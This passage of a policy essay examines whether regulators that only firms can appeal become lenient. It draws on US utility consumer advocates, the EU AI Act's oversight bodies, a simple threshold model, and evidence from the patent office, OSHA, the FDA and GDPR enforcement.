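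Democrats were also much more likely to create an advocate when they expected to lose power. Holburn and Vanden Bergh estimated the party's prospects from how long it had held the governor's office and how large its majorities had been. Democrats with the weakest prospects had a 20% chance of creating an advocate in a given year, while those with the strongest had less than 1%. Politicians who expected to stay in power could keep watching the regulator themselves, but those who expected to lose it wanted an organisation that would keep opposing the utilities after they had gone and that their successors would find hard to abolish. This pattern appeared only for advocates who represented households, or households and commercial customers, and not for those who also represented industry, which was already well organised.

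An AI advocate would probably have similar origins. Politicians who wanted strict AI rules would create it, and their opponents would see it as a way to constrain them. The idea could still be a good one, since people harmed by weak enforcement do need protection from a change of government, but the advocate would be harder to describe as a neutral voice of the public.

### Which AI bodies could take the role

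The AI Act's scientific panel is the obvious candidate to bring appeals about models. Its experts understand the technology and have already criticised developers' security practices. The panel can alert the AI Office to dangerous models and ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, although the Commission may refuse. The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers, declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, so they could read sensitive files that a campaign group could not.

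However, the Commission selects the panel's members, and their job is to advise the office they would be challenging. The panel is also not a legal person, so it can't sue. If it challenged the office, officials might share less information with it. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect the reverse, because people have more reason to build trust with someone who has power over them. They give the example of an employer who ignores a worker until colleagues elect that worker as a safety representative with power to stop production. Officials in Brussels might likewise pay more attention to a panel that could challenge them, although the Commission, unlike the employer, would choose the representatives.

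National market surveillance authorities have the best route for contesting decisions about AI systems, since the AI Office has to answer their requests within four months. All 27 member states have such authorities, so if one is too friendly with a developer, another can make the request. An authority that lacks technical staff can also call on the panel's experts, and under the July 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, governments will pay them the same rate as the Commission does. But these authorities depend on the Office's cooperation in other cases and may be reluctant to embarrass it.

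Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents about high-risk systems from the market surveillance authority, which must reply without undue delay. The AI Office handles these requests for the systems it supervises. However, the main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. An equality body is also better placed to challenge a discriminatory hiring program than a model that escapes from its test environment.

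Civil-society groups have the most freedom to criticise. Pi and colleagues found that public-interest groups coordinated lawsuits, lobbied regulators and ran campaigns, and that unions and employee groups often acted before any harm had happened. Ayres and Braithwaite thought tripartism would be simplest in workplaces, where workers see the dangers every day. One Australian state had 14,000 workplace safety representatives and 200 government inspectors. An AI developer's employees would be similarly well placed to know whether a test environment was sealed, though they might be reluctant to object if they held valuable shares in the company.

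The table compares these bodies with an American utility advocate on the three powers that tripartism involves.

| Body | Access to the regulator's information | Part in the decision | Power to go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| US utility advocate | Everything the utility files | Full participant in the hearing | Can appeal |
| Scientific panel | What the Commission shares or agrees to request | Advises and sends alerts | None |
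| National market surveillance authority | Progress reports on cases it requested, without confidential details | Can request a case about a system; hears in advance about a ban or recall in its market | Its government can challenge the decision |
| Fundamental-rights authority | Documents about high-risk systems | Can raise concerns | Has to meet the ordinary EU test |
| Civil-society group | What the Office publishes | None as of right | Has to meet the ordinary EU test |

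The AI Act therefore divides the three powers of a utility advocate among several bodies, and no body has all of them in a case about a model.

### Who chooses the advocate, and who pays?

Critics can reasonably ask why one group should speak for everyone. A government that chooses the group may pick one that won't cause trouble, especially if the government wants weak enforcement. Governors appoint the consumer advocate in 15 states and attorneys general do so in seven, so the same governor may influence both the regulator and its main critic. One response is to take the choice away from the body under challenge, for example by letting Parliament or a court decide who may challenge the Commission. Designating several groups also helps, since a minister would find it harder to control four organisations than one.

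An appointed advocate also has much less power than critics sometimes suggest, because it can demand reasons or bring a case, but the regulator or a court still decides. An advocate with an eccentric view of the public interest would lose most of its cases, although it would use up officials' time.

A bigger problem is that politicians can weaken an advocate's office by cutting its budget. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate, and several had given theirs more powers. But in 2011 Ohio's legislature sharply cut the budget of its consumers' counsel, even though a levy on utilities paid for the office and the cut saved taxpayers nothing. Later that decade, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy paid $4.3 million for the help of an official who was about to chair the state's utility commission, as the company admitted in 2021.

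South Carolina took its consumer advocate out of utility cases in 2004. The office that took over had to consider the utilities' financial health as well as customers' interests. In 2017 two utilities abandoned a pair of half-built nuclear reactors, for which customers had already paid about $2 billion. The next year, the legislature let the advocate back into utility cases. Lawmakers could make such changes harder by setting the advocate's budget as a fixed share of a levy, though a later legislature could still repeal the law.

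Groups funded by donations depend on their donors rather than on politicians. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety organisations, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. If a group funded by Coefficient Giving asked the AI Office to act against OpenAI, it would face questions about its motives even if its evidence was good. Disclosure rules would let a court or regulator take the funding into account, and a group with different donors could bring a case against Anthropic.

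## Does a one-sided right of appeal make regulators lenient?

Many supporters of wider appeal rights believe that a regulator that only firms can take to court will learn to go easy on firms. In the earlier example of 100 suspected breaches, the regulator was even-handed and one-sided appeals skewed the results afterwards. If these supporters are right, officials also drop good cases before any judge sees them. This is plausible because officials dislike losing in court, and even winning takes months of work. But officials also worry about newspapers, ministers and accidents that happen after they close a case, and these worries can make them stricter.

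### A model of the decision

Suppose an official at the AI Office has to either fine a developer or close the case. She thinks the developer broke the rules with probability *q*. She gains *B* from a correct fine and loses *L* from fining an innocent developer. If she fines the developer, it appeals with probability *a*, and she then loses *c* in staff time, legal fees and embarrassment. If she closes the case, an outsider challenges that decision with probability *b*, and she then loses *d*.

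On average, fining is worth *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *ac*, and closing the case is worth −*bd*. She should therefore fine the developer only if

*q* > (*L* + *ac* − *bd*) / (*B* + *L*)

The table shows how sure the regulator has to be before she imposes a fine, if *B* and *L* are both 10, each kind of challenge costs 4, and developers appeal 90% of fines.

| Chance that an outsider challenges a closed case | Threshold for a fine |
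|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 50% |

If nobody could appeal, the threshold would also be 50%. The developer's right of appeal raises it by 18 points, to 68%, and an outsider's right cancels that increase only if outsiders use it as often as developers use theirs. A right that outsiders use in one case in 20 barely lowers the threshold. If the Office's cases were spread evenly from certain innocence to certain guilt, the 68% threshold would make it drop 18 of every 50 cases that would otherwise have ended in a fine.

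The effect is smaller when more is at stake. If *B* and *L* are each 100 and an appeal still costs 4, the threshold is only 52%. But developers fight large fines harder, so *c* would probably rise too.

The model includes the burden of appeals but not their ability to correct mistakes. If the court always cancels a wrongful fine, fining an innocent developer does lasting harm only in the 10% of cases in which the developer doesn't appeal. The average harm from a wrongful fine then falls from 10 to 1, and the threshold falls to 42%, so a one-sided right of appeal makes the official more willing to fine than she would be with no appeals. But if the burden of an appeal on her is 5 instead of 4, the threshold is back at 50%. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether appeals make her more or less lenient, because that depends on how much she minds being in court compared with how much she minds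 punishing the innocent.

The regulator may also start out too strict. If big cases help her career, so that a correct fine is worth 20 to her, then without appeals she fines whenever she is at least 33% sure of a violation. The developer's right of appeal raises that threshold to 45%, which is closer to the 50% that would be right if wrongly fining and wrongly not fining were equally bad.

Finally, the official in the model has only two choices, whereas a real official can impose a smaller fine, accept commitments or keep investigating until she is more certain. Leniency may therefore appear as cheap settlements and long delays, while the number of cases stays the same.

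### People who benefit from a mistake don't complain

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) studies a similar problem in government offices. Managers often learn of mistakes from complaints, but people complain only about mistakes that hurt them. The paper shows that officials then have a reason to give people what they want. In its model, an official has imperfect evidence about whether a person deserves a benefit, while the person knows the truth. The official's manager can learn the truth by investigating, and penalises the official for a wrong decision.

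Suppose an official is 80% sure that an applicant doesn't qualify. If managers investigate every complaint and nothing else, refusing carries a 20% risk of a penalty. Granting the benefit carries no risk, although it would be wrong four times out of five. To make honesty the safer choice, managers have to check at least a quarter of the grants that nobody complained about. If they can check only a tenth of them, they have to ignore 60% of the justified complaints.

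Prendergast concludes that even a well-run office will ignore some justified complaints, check some cases that nobody complained about, and let officials take longer to be surer of their decisions. The argument is purely theoretical and uses no dataset. Its examples come from news reports, such as one from 2000 that said American tax auditors had become timid after Congress increased oversight of them.

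A developer under investigation is in the applicant's position, since it will never complain that the AI Office wrongly let it off. But a hospital or a rival might complain, which would give the Office's overseers information that Prendergast's managers can get only by checking files at random. This works only if most outside complaints are justified. Prendergast assumes that investigations always reveal the truth, so nobody has a reason to make a baseless complaint. An earlier article, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002), concludes that complaints from people who want something other than the public interest can make decisions worse, and that it may be efficient to restrict such complaints. Random checks of closed files avoid that problem and don't require a lawsuit.

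### Commissioners who want a quiet life

The best statistical evidence that officials avoid complaints comes from the American commissions that set electricity prices. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007, published in a journal in 2009) starts from the fact that a utility knows its own costs, while the commissioners have to estimate them. The utility tells the press if they cut prices by mistake, but says nothing if they mistakenly leave prices too high. This matters little to good commissioners, who are usually right, but weaker ones can protect their reputations by being generous to the utility, since nobody will find out about those errors.

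In Leaver's model, the bias toward leniency disappears if the public learns the truth about every decision or about none. If only consumers could expose mistakes, the less able commissioners would be too tough instead.

A utility asks for a price review when its costs rise, but when they fall the commission has to start one itself. Leaver reasoned that commissioners with short terms in office worry more about their next job, so they should start fewer of these reviews. The theory that firms corrupt their regulators predicts the opposite, because a long term gives a firm more time to build a corrupt relationship. Leaver tested the two theories on 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990:

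- Lengthening a term from five years to six raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for utilities whose operating costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most.
- Five states changed the length of their terms, and four of them ended up with shorter ones. The share of utilities under review fell from 64% to 5% in those five states and from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms. With so few states, the 26-point gap has a standard error of 15 points.
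- An extra year in office went with lower household prices, which Leaver valued at about $20 a year per household. That figure assumes a household used about 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times what a typical American home did, so $6 or $7 is more realistic.

These results fit Leaver's theory much better than the corruption theory, but the yearbooks that recorded the reviews often did not show whether the utility or the commission had asked for them. Leaver argues that if utilities had driven the results by asking for increases, longer terms would have been associated with higher prices. Longer terms also give commissioners more experience, which might itself make them more willing to start a review, and Leaver could not follow individual commissioners to check this.

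The more important limitation for appeal rights is that Leaver compared officials' lengths of office, while utilities could appeal against price decisions throughout the period. The study therefore shows how the threat of complaint affects officials, but it doesn't separate the effect of lawsuits from that of bad publicity. Comparing states with and without a consumer advocate would be a closer test. Leaver recommends helping users to organise and publishing independent audits that reveal good decisions as well as bad ones, neither of which involves a new right to sue.

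### The patent office

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. For most of its history, the US Patent and Trademark Office worked under almost exactly the one-sided rule that critics of AI enforcement describe. If the office refused a patent, the applicant could appeal to a specialist court (since 1982, the Federal Circuit), but a company that thought the office had wrongly granted a patent to someone else mostly could not. In the year to September 2010, the office's internal appeal board received 12,380 appeals from applicants it had refused. *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?* (Ouellette, 2011) counts at most 96 cases that could have involved outsiders contesting a granted patent, less than 1% of the total.

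Wasserman (2011), in *The PTO's Asymmetric Incentives*, argued that an office that wants to avoid the court's scrutiny will grant too many patents. Masur (2011), in *Patent Inflation*, made the same argument and added that the office's standards loosen over time. Because the office grants anything plausible, the court sees mainly weak applications that the office has refused. The court has overturned about 15% of these refusals since 1982, and each reversal may create a precedent that widens what people can patent. The office then loosens its standards to avoid reversal under the new precedent, and the process repeats.

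Other areas of law also allow appeals by only one side. American prosecutors, for example, can't appeal an acquittal. But as Masur points out, an acquittal gives the defendant no rights over anybody else, whereas a patent owner can sue people who had no part in the proceedings. A decision to leave a dangerous model on the market is more like a bad patent than an acquittal, because both harm outsiders.

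Ouellette tested Masur's second step by reading all 324 patentability rulings that the Federal Circuit published in 1990, 2000 and 2008–2010. Only 25 of them overturned or set aside a refusal by the patent office, and later cases cited those 25 significantly less often than the others. Lawsuits between companies and Supreme Court decisions seem to have shaped the law more. Ouellette also noted that the one-sided right of appeal existed long before people began complaining about lax patent law. But Ouellette accepted that the office leans towards granting patents, which is the part of Masur's theory that concerns regulators' behaviour.

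The office has not always behaved as if it feared the court, either. Rai (2011), in *Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?*, describes three areas of law in which the office kept making an argument that the judges had already rejected. In one of them, it refused a patent on a gene because scientists already knew a general method for finding such genes. It lost in court in 1993, made the same argument in another case and lost again in 1995. Rai thinks officials wanted to avoid a flood of dubious applications and protect the office's reputation. The office eventually gave in on all three, although it won on genes in 2009, after the Supreme Court had changed the law.

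Frakes and Wasserman thought there was very little hard evidence that the patent office was lenient, so they looked for some in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* A high grant rate isn't enough to show leniency, since most applications might deserve a patent. Using records of 4.7 million applications over about 20 years, they compared fields in which refused applicants often file again with fields in which they seldom do. When the office was short of resources, it became more generous in the first group. Refusing an application in those fields creates more work, because applicants can file again as often as they like, while a grant ends the matter. The office had a backlog of over 600,000 applications, and nearly 40% were repeats. In earlier work, they had also found that the office granted more patents when it needed money, since more than half of its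 patent budget came from fees that only successful applicants pay.

The strongest evidence suggests that workload and money make the patent office lenient, and there is much weaker evidence that fear of the court does. But refiling is also a one-sided way to contest a decision, because refused applicants can burden the office without going to court, while people harmed by a bad patent have no equivalent. In the model, both refiling and appeals make it more burdensome for the office to refuse an application.

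In 2011, Congress gave outsiders a better way to challenge granted patents, by asking the patent office itself to review them. This route has come to depend heavily on the office's willingness to hear challenges. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) reports that the office agreed to hear about 65% of them in October 2024 and about 37% in February 2026. The law bars courts from reviewing its decisions on whether to hear a challenge. According to Intel's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which Intel and others filed with the Supreme Court in July, the Federal Circuit has applied that bar even to lawsuits against the office's general rules on which challenges to accept. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Tees Up Appeals Fight Over Unilateral Rulings* reports that the Federal Circuit has also generally let the office end challenges it had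 already agreed to hear. An AI law that let outsiders object only with the regulator's permission could have the same problem.

### Workers and workplace safety

American workplace safety law gives the people at risk only a very narrow right to contest decisions. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds a hazard issues a citation, which sets a date for fixing it and may carry a fine. The employer has 15 working days to contest any part of the citation before an independent commission, and can then take the case to a federal appeals court. Workers and their unions can contest only the date, by arguing that it gives the employer too long.

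Suppose an inspector finds two unguarded saws, cites the factory for one of them, fines it $1,000 and allows 60 days for repairs. The employer can argue that the saw was safe or that $1,000 is too much. A worker who lost a finger on the other saw can argue only that 60 days is too long. Workers may join the hearing if the employer contests the citation, but the Supreme Court held in 1985 that the labour secretary may withdraw a citation even when the union objects.

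An employer that contests a citation in good faith doesn't have to fix the hazard until the commission has ruled. So an official who wants a saw guarded next week has a good reason to lower the fine in exchange for a promise not to contest the citation. The result looks lenient, though the worker may well prefer it to a full fine and a year's delay. It's hard to measure how much of this the one-sided rule causes, because the rule has covered federal inspections from the start and there is no earlier period for comparison.

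The same law gives workers stronger rights when an inspector refuses to issue any citation. They can ask for an informal review and must get written reasons for the result. People who complain to the AI Office about a model have neither of these rights.

### Why drug regulators are cautious

The record of the FDA, the US drug regulator, suggests that appeal rights are not the main influence on regulators. A company can take a refusal to a federal appeals court, while people who object to an approval usually struggle to get standing to sue, as the doctors who challenged mifepristone found. That imbalance should lead the FDA to approve too many drugs, yet since the 1970s economists have mostly accused it of excessive caution. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after 1962, when Congress began requiring proof that they worked.

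Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes this caution to the FDA's concern for its reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency's influence depends on doctors, scientists, journalists and Congress trusting it to protect patients. The FDA's most famous success was keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, off the American market. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the official who had held up the application. If an official approves a drug like thalidomide, newspapers will report on the victims, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that the FDA could have saved them.

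Publicity can also make the FDA faster. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters to demand quicker access to drugs, and within weeks the agency issued new rules to speed up the approval of treatments for life-threatening diseases. In a 2002 article on 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed since 1977, Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs sooner if the press wrote more about the disease or if a wealthier organisation represented the patients.

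The model can include this kind of pressure. Suppose outsiders can't challenge a closed case, but the official expects blame worth 7.2 if she closes one in which there was a real breach. Her threshold then falls from 68% back to 50%. If she expects more blame, she becomes too strict, even though only the firm can appeal. Officials expect this blame only if they think the public will find out, so it does little to make them act on a breach that hasn't yet caused an accident.

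Two other things may explain the FDA's caution. Drug companies seldom sue over a refusal, partly because they will need the same officials to approve their next product, so the right to appeal may put little pressure on the FDA. The law also keeps a drug off the market until the FDA acts, so delay makes the FDA stricter. Delay makes the AI Office more lenient, because the models it supervises are already on sale.

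The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because inventors also have to wait for the patent office, yet it errs towards granting patents. Bad patents don't have victims whom newspapers can photograph, which supports Carpenter's emphasis on publicity. But reputation has been used to explain opposite behaviours. Rai uses it to explain why the patent office resisted a court, Leaver to explain why commissioners gave in to utilities, and Carpenter to explain both delay and speed at the FDA. Reputation can help predict what officials will do only if we know beforehand whose opinion they care about and which mistakes those people will notice.

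### Telling the explanations apart

The right reform depends on which of these explanations is correct. The table shows what should make a lenient regulator stricter under each.

| Reason for leniency | What should make the regulator stricter |
|---|---|
| Fear of appeals by firms | Outsiders get a right to sue and use it often |
| Fear of embarrassment | An independent auditor publishes wrongly closed cases as well as wrongful fines, even if nobody new can sue |
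| Too much work | The budget grows, with no change in appeal rights |
| Closeness to firms | Officials rotate between firms, or can't take jobs in the industry |

Fear of appeals and overwork are the two explanations for leniency that are hardest to tell apart, because fighting an appeal takes staff away from other cases. Letting outsiders sue would also add to the workload, so it could correct a bias against enforcement and still reduce enforcement overall.

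A good test would need a legislature to give outsiders a right of appeal in some kinds of case but not others, so that researchers could compare the two before and after the change. An experiment in China came close to a clean test of the effect of publicity by varying whether citizens complained about polluters in public or in private (see the section on environmental regulation).

Researchers also need a better measure of leniency than the number of fines or the regulator's success rate in court. The number of fines rises when there are more breaches, and the success rate can be misleading. In the earlier example with evenly spread cases, an official with a 50% threshold imposes 25% of her fines on innocent developers, compared with 16% for an official with a 68% threshold, so the more timid official has the better record in court.

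The cases nearest the threshold for a fine are more informative. If officials think wrongly fining a company is as bad as wrongly clearing one, and appeals don't affect them, about half of the weakest cases that they decide to fine should turn out to be real breaches. If the share is closer to 70%, something is making them hold back. To estimate the share, an auditor could ask experienced investigators from elsewhere to judge the evidence in a random sample of cases without seeing the outcomes. Members of the AI Act's scientific panel could do this for the AI Office, since they can already read confidential files. But the Office will probably decide only a handful of model cases a year, so collecting a useful sample would take a long time. Data protection authorities handle thousands of complaints a year. In Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose records the next section examines, complainants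 already have some right to take the regulator to court.

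## Data protection: does a right to sue the regulator change what it does?

Since the EU's GDPR took effect in May 2018, people who complain to a data protection authority have been able to sue it for rejecting or ignoring their complaint. The AI Act gives complainants no such right. Complainants have used the GDPR right to win important rulings on what the law means, but there is much less evidence that it has made authorities punish more breaches.

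### Articles 77 and 78

Article 77 lets people who think that a company or public body has misused their personal data complain to an authority, usually in the country where they live or work. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and report the outcome. Article 78, which GDPR.eu's *Right to an effective judicial remedy against a supervisory authority* reproduces, adds two rights to go to court:

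- Any person or firm may challenge a legally binding decision that concerns them.
- A complainant may sue if the authority doesn't handle the complaint, or gives no news of its progress or outcome within three months.

Suppose a dating app sells a user's location to advertisers and she complains to the data protection authority in January. If the authority decides in March that the app did nothing wrong, she can ask a judge to review the decision. If she has heard nothing by May, she can sue the authority for not responding, because the GDPR requires it to update her within three months. The GDPR doesn't require a decision in that time, so an authority that writes every quarter to say it is still working on the case has arguably done enough.

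Article 80 lets non-profit organisations act for complainants. The best known is noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded in Vienna. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it has 20 staff and 460 pending cases.

### How the Court of Justice read them

Schrems's first case predates the GDPR. In June 2013, as a law student, he complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The authority refused to investigate because the European Commission had decided in 2000 that a scheme called Safe Harbour protected such data well enough. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the authority still had to examine the complaint with due diligence, and that a complainant must be able to challenge a rejection in court. The Court also struck down Safe Harbour, on which thousands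 of American companies relied.

This left open how closely a judge should review the rejection of a complaint. German authorities argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a court should check only that the authority had considered it and replied. In December 2023 the Court of Justice disagreed in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A German court had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted this information after six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years, and the authority in Hesse saw nothing wrong with that. The Court held that national judges must be able to review all the facts and the law themselves, and that SCHUFA could not keep the data for longer than the public register did. SCHUFA had already switched to six months that spring, soon after the Court's adviser sided with the complainants.

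A complainant therefore gets something close to a merits appeal on whether a company broke the law, but a court reviews the authority's choice of response only to check that it stayed within its discretion. In a case from Hesse, a bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that they had not copied the data or passed it on. The authority took no action against the bank, and the customer went to court to demand a fine. In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that nobody has a right to have someone else fined, and that an authority may exceptionally take no measure at all if the company has already ended the breach and made sure that it won't happen again.

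In January 2025 the Court considered how many complaints one person may make. An Austrian had lodged 77 in about 20 months, mostly against companies that had not answered requests for his data in time, and the authority refused to deal with any more. The Court held that a large number does not by itself make complaints excessive. To charge a fee or refuse complaints as excessive, an authority has to show that the complainant meant to abuse the system. The ruling protects people whose data many companies misuse, but it removes a simple way for a small authority to control its workload. noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* describes waits of three years for decisions on illegal cookie banners, although Austrian law allows six months.

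All of these cases concern people complaining about their own data, but Belgium has opened appeals to others. Its law let only the parties to a case appeal against the authority's decisions, until the Constitutional Court found in January 2023 that this unlawfully excluded others with an interest in the outcome. Global Data Review expected the ruling to increase pressure on the authority from campaign groups and from competitors dissatisfied with its investigations. A company that has paid to comply with the law can now try to overturn a decision that clears a rival.

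### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including a version of Article 78, *Right to an effective judicial remedy against the Commissioner*. But the Data Protection Act 2018 treats firms and complainants differently. A firm can appeal a fine or an order to a tribunal, which may reconsider the facts and substitute its own decision. In 2021 the tribunal cut a London pharmacy's fine from £275,000 to £92,000, partly because the pharmacy had left far fewer patient documents in unlocked containers than the Information Commissioner had estimated.

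Section 166 of the Act lets a complainant ask the same tribunal to order the Commissioner to take appropriate steps to respond, or to report on progress. In 2018 Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, and Michael Veale, an academic, complained about the online auctions in which advertisers receive details of people's browsing. The Commissioner's office reported in 2019 that parts of this trade were unlawful, but closed their complaint before taking any enforcement action. They tried to use section 166 to challenge the closure, but in 2021 the Upper Tribunal held that the section deals with procedure and can't be used to get a different outcome.

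A complainant who objects to the outcome has to seek judicial review in the ordinary courts, which offers little. Ben Delo, a founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, complained that the payments company Wise had withheld some of his data. The Commissioner read the correspondence, thought Wise had probably complied and closed the case. In October 2023 the Court of Appeal held that the Commissioner doesn't have to reach a firm conclusion on every complaint and may decide how far to investigate each one. By then Delo had obtained the data from Wise after suing the company.

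American complainants can do even less. In 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, about a Google social network that had exposed Gmail users' contacts. The complaint led to a settlement that bound Google for 20 years. When Google announced in January 2012 that it would combine users' data from all its services, EPIC thought this broke the settlement and sued to make the FTC enforce it. A federal judge dismissed the case within weeks, holding under *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts could not make the FTC act, and an appeals court agreed. The judge therefore did not decide whether Google was breaking the settlement. In August 2012 the FTC used the same settlement to fine Google $22.5 million for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

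### What happens to complaints

National data protection authorities in the EU issued fines in 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025). noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, but its figures come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities sit together. The table shows six countries' results alongside the change in each authority's budget, with the budget figures taken from EDPB (2023).

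| Country | Share of cases that ended in a fine, 2018–2023 | Change in budget, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | +6% |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | +100% |
| Greece | 2.65% | −15% |
| Ireland | 0.26% | +64% |
| France | 0.10% | +39% |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | +62% |

Article 78 applies in all six countries, so it can't explain why Slovakia's share is more than 200 times the Dutch one. Budget growth can't explain it either, since Greece's authority was the only one whose budget shrank, yet it fined far more often than Ireland's or France's.

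The share of cases that end in a fine is a poor measure of strictness. Authorities count cases differently, and some include tips they never formally investigated. Fines also vary enormously in size. Slovakia's largest by May 2021 was €50,000, while Ireland, with one of the lowest shares, imposed by far the highest total because Meta, Google and TikTok have their European headquarters there. The Dutch authority's €290 million fine on Uber in 2024 came too late for noyb's figures. Many complaints also don't call for a fine, because the complainant only wants a copy of some data and gets it.

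Authorities blame a lack of resources. In the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2021), 82% of them said their budget was too small and 86% said they had too few staff. The French authority received 13,585 complaints in 2020 and had 63 people working on complaints and enforcement, or about one new complaint per person every working day. The Irish authority had 34 complaints a year for each employee doing this work, but it had to investigate some of the world's richest companies.

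For its 2024 report *GDPR in practice*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed officials from all 27 member states. Many said that the volume of complaints, some of them trivial, left too little time for investigations of their own choosing. This supports the worry that outsiders can distort a regulator's priorities. But the problem is a side effect of the duty to handle every complaint, so a right to sue without that duty might do less damage.

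The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *2023 DPA report* (2023) found that the Irish data protection authority closed 83% of the cross-border complaints it received by "amicable resolution", a quicker process in which the company satisfies the complainant and the authority makes no finding. This is often what the complainant wants, but it does nothing for other users whose data the company treats the same way, and a satisfied complainant has no reason to go to court on those users' behalf.

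Complaints that authorities don't settle can take much longer. *5 Years of the GDPR* (noyb, 2023) reports that more than 85% of noyb's roughly 800 cases were still undecided in May 2023, and that 470 had waited over 18 months, though noyb chooses unusually contentious cases. The EDPB's average times are shorter, from two months in Spain to 18 in Romania, but they cover only closed complaints, so a case that lasts eight years doesn't count until it ends.

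### Ireland's unpaid fines

One such case ended in September 2026, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. The complaints went back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). By 9 November Google had gone to court. The DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines since 2018, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

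Irish law explains most of this gap. A fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and if the company appeals, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can't collect anything until the appeal is over. The DPC's *Fines* lists every fine up to April 2026. Large technology companies received 13 and were appealing against 11. They had paid the other two, a €17 million fine on Meta and a €450,000 fine on Twitter. The remaining 22 fines went to councils, banks, health bodies and similar organisations, which had paid 19. The technology companies' appeal rate of 85% is close to the 90% in the previous section's threshold model.

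By contrast, an appeal to the EU courts doesn't suspend a fine imposed by the European Commission, although the Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment while the case lasts. A developer fined by the AI Office would therefore gain much less from appealing merely to delay payment.

An appeal can also suspend an order to change a company's behaviour. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China and ordered it to suspend the transfers. TikTok asked the High Court to put the decision on hold, and the court agreed. The judge found that "the evidence of loss is robust" while the possibility of harm to users' rights was "far from certain" (Irish Legal News, *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*). The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in April 2026.

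Two months later TikTok lost on most of its 11 grounds of appeal. The High Court upheld the finding that the transfers broke the law, but told the DPC to reconsider the order suspending them. TikTok can continue the transfers in the meantime (Stanciuc 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). The judge's reasoning on the delay may have been right on the evidence, but like the American injury test it favours firms, because a company can document what an order will cost it, while the harm to millions of users is uncertain and small for each of them.

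Outside Ireland, many appeals against fines succeed at least in part. The EDPB's 2021 overview covers about 760 of these appeals that courts had decided by May of that year. Courts annulled 25% of the decisions, modified 11% and confirmed 64%. Some reductions were large. In 2020 a court in Bonn cut the telecoms company 1&1's fine from €9.55 million to €900,000.

Companies choose which fines to challenge, so these rates don't mean that authorities get a third of their fines wrong. The overview has no figures for appeals by complainants, so it doesn't show how often courts find authorities too lenient.

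### Regulators who could overrule Ireland

Ireland's data protection regulator imposed some of its largest fines because regulators in other countries insisted on them. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country where it has its main office leads the case and sends the others a draft decision. The others can object, and if the regulators can't agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision.

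In December 2020 Ireland's DPC proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it handled their data. Other authorities objected, the EDPB told the DPC to reassess the amount, and in 2021 the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million. In 2023 the DPC wanted to order Meta to stop sending data to the United States without fining it. The EDPB required a fine, and the DPC set it at €1.2 billion, still the largest under the GDPR. Schrems had started this dispute in 2013, and his lawsuit forced the DPC to look into it, but Meta was fined only because other regulators insisted. Meta is still contesting the fine.

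Other authorities did not object to the DPC's later fines on LinkedIn, Meta and TikTok, which totalled more than €1 billion. The DPC may have learned to propose penalties that the other authorities would accept. But it also had new leadership from 2024 and clearer case law by then, so the fines don't prove that being overruled made it stricter.

The DPC asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's instructions to investigate Meta's companies more widely, and lost in January 2025. The case arose from complaints that noyb filed in 2018. The complainants could not have started this lawsuit between two public bodies themselves, but they benefited from it.

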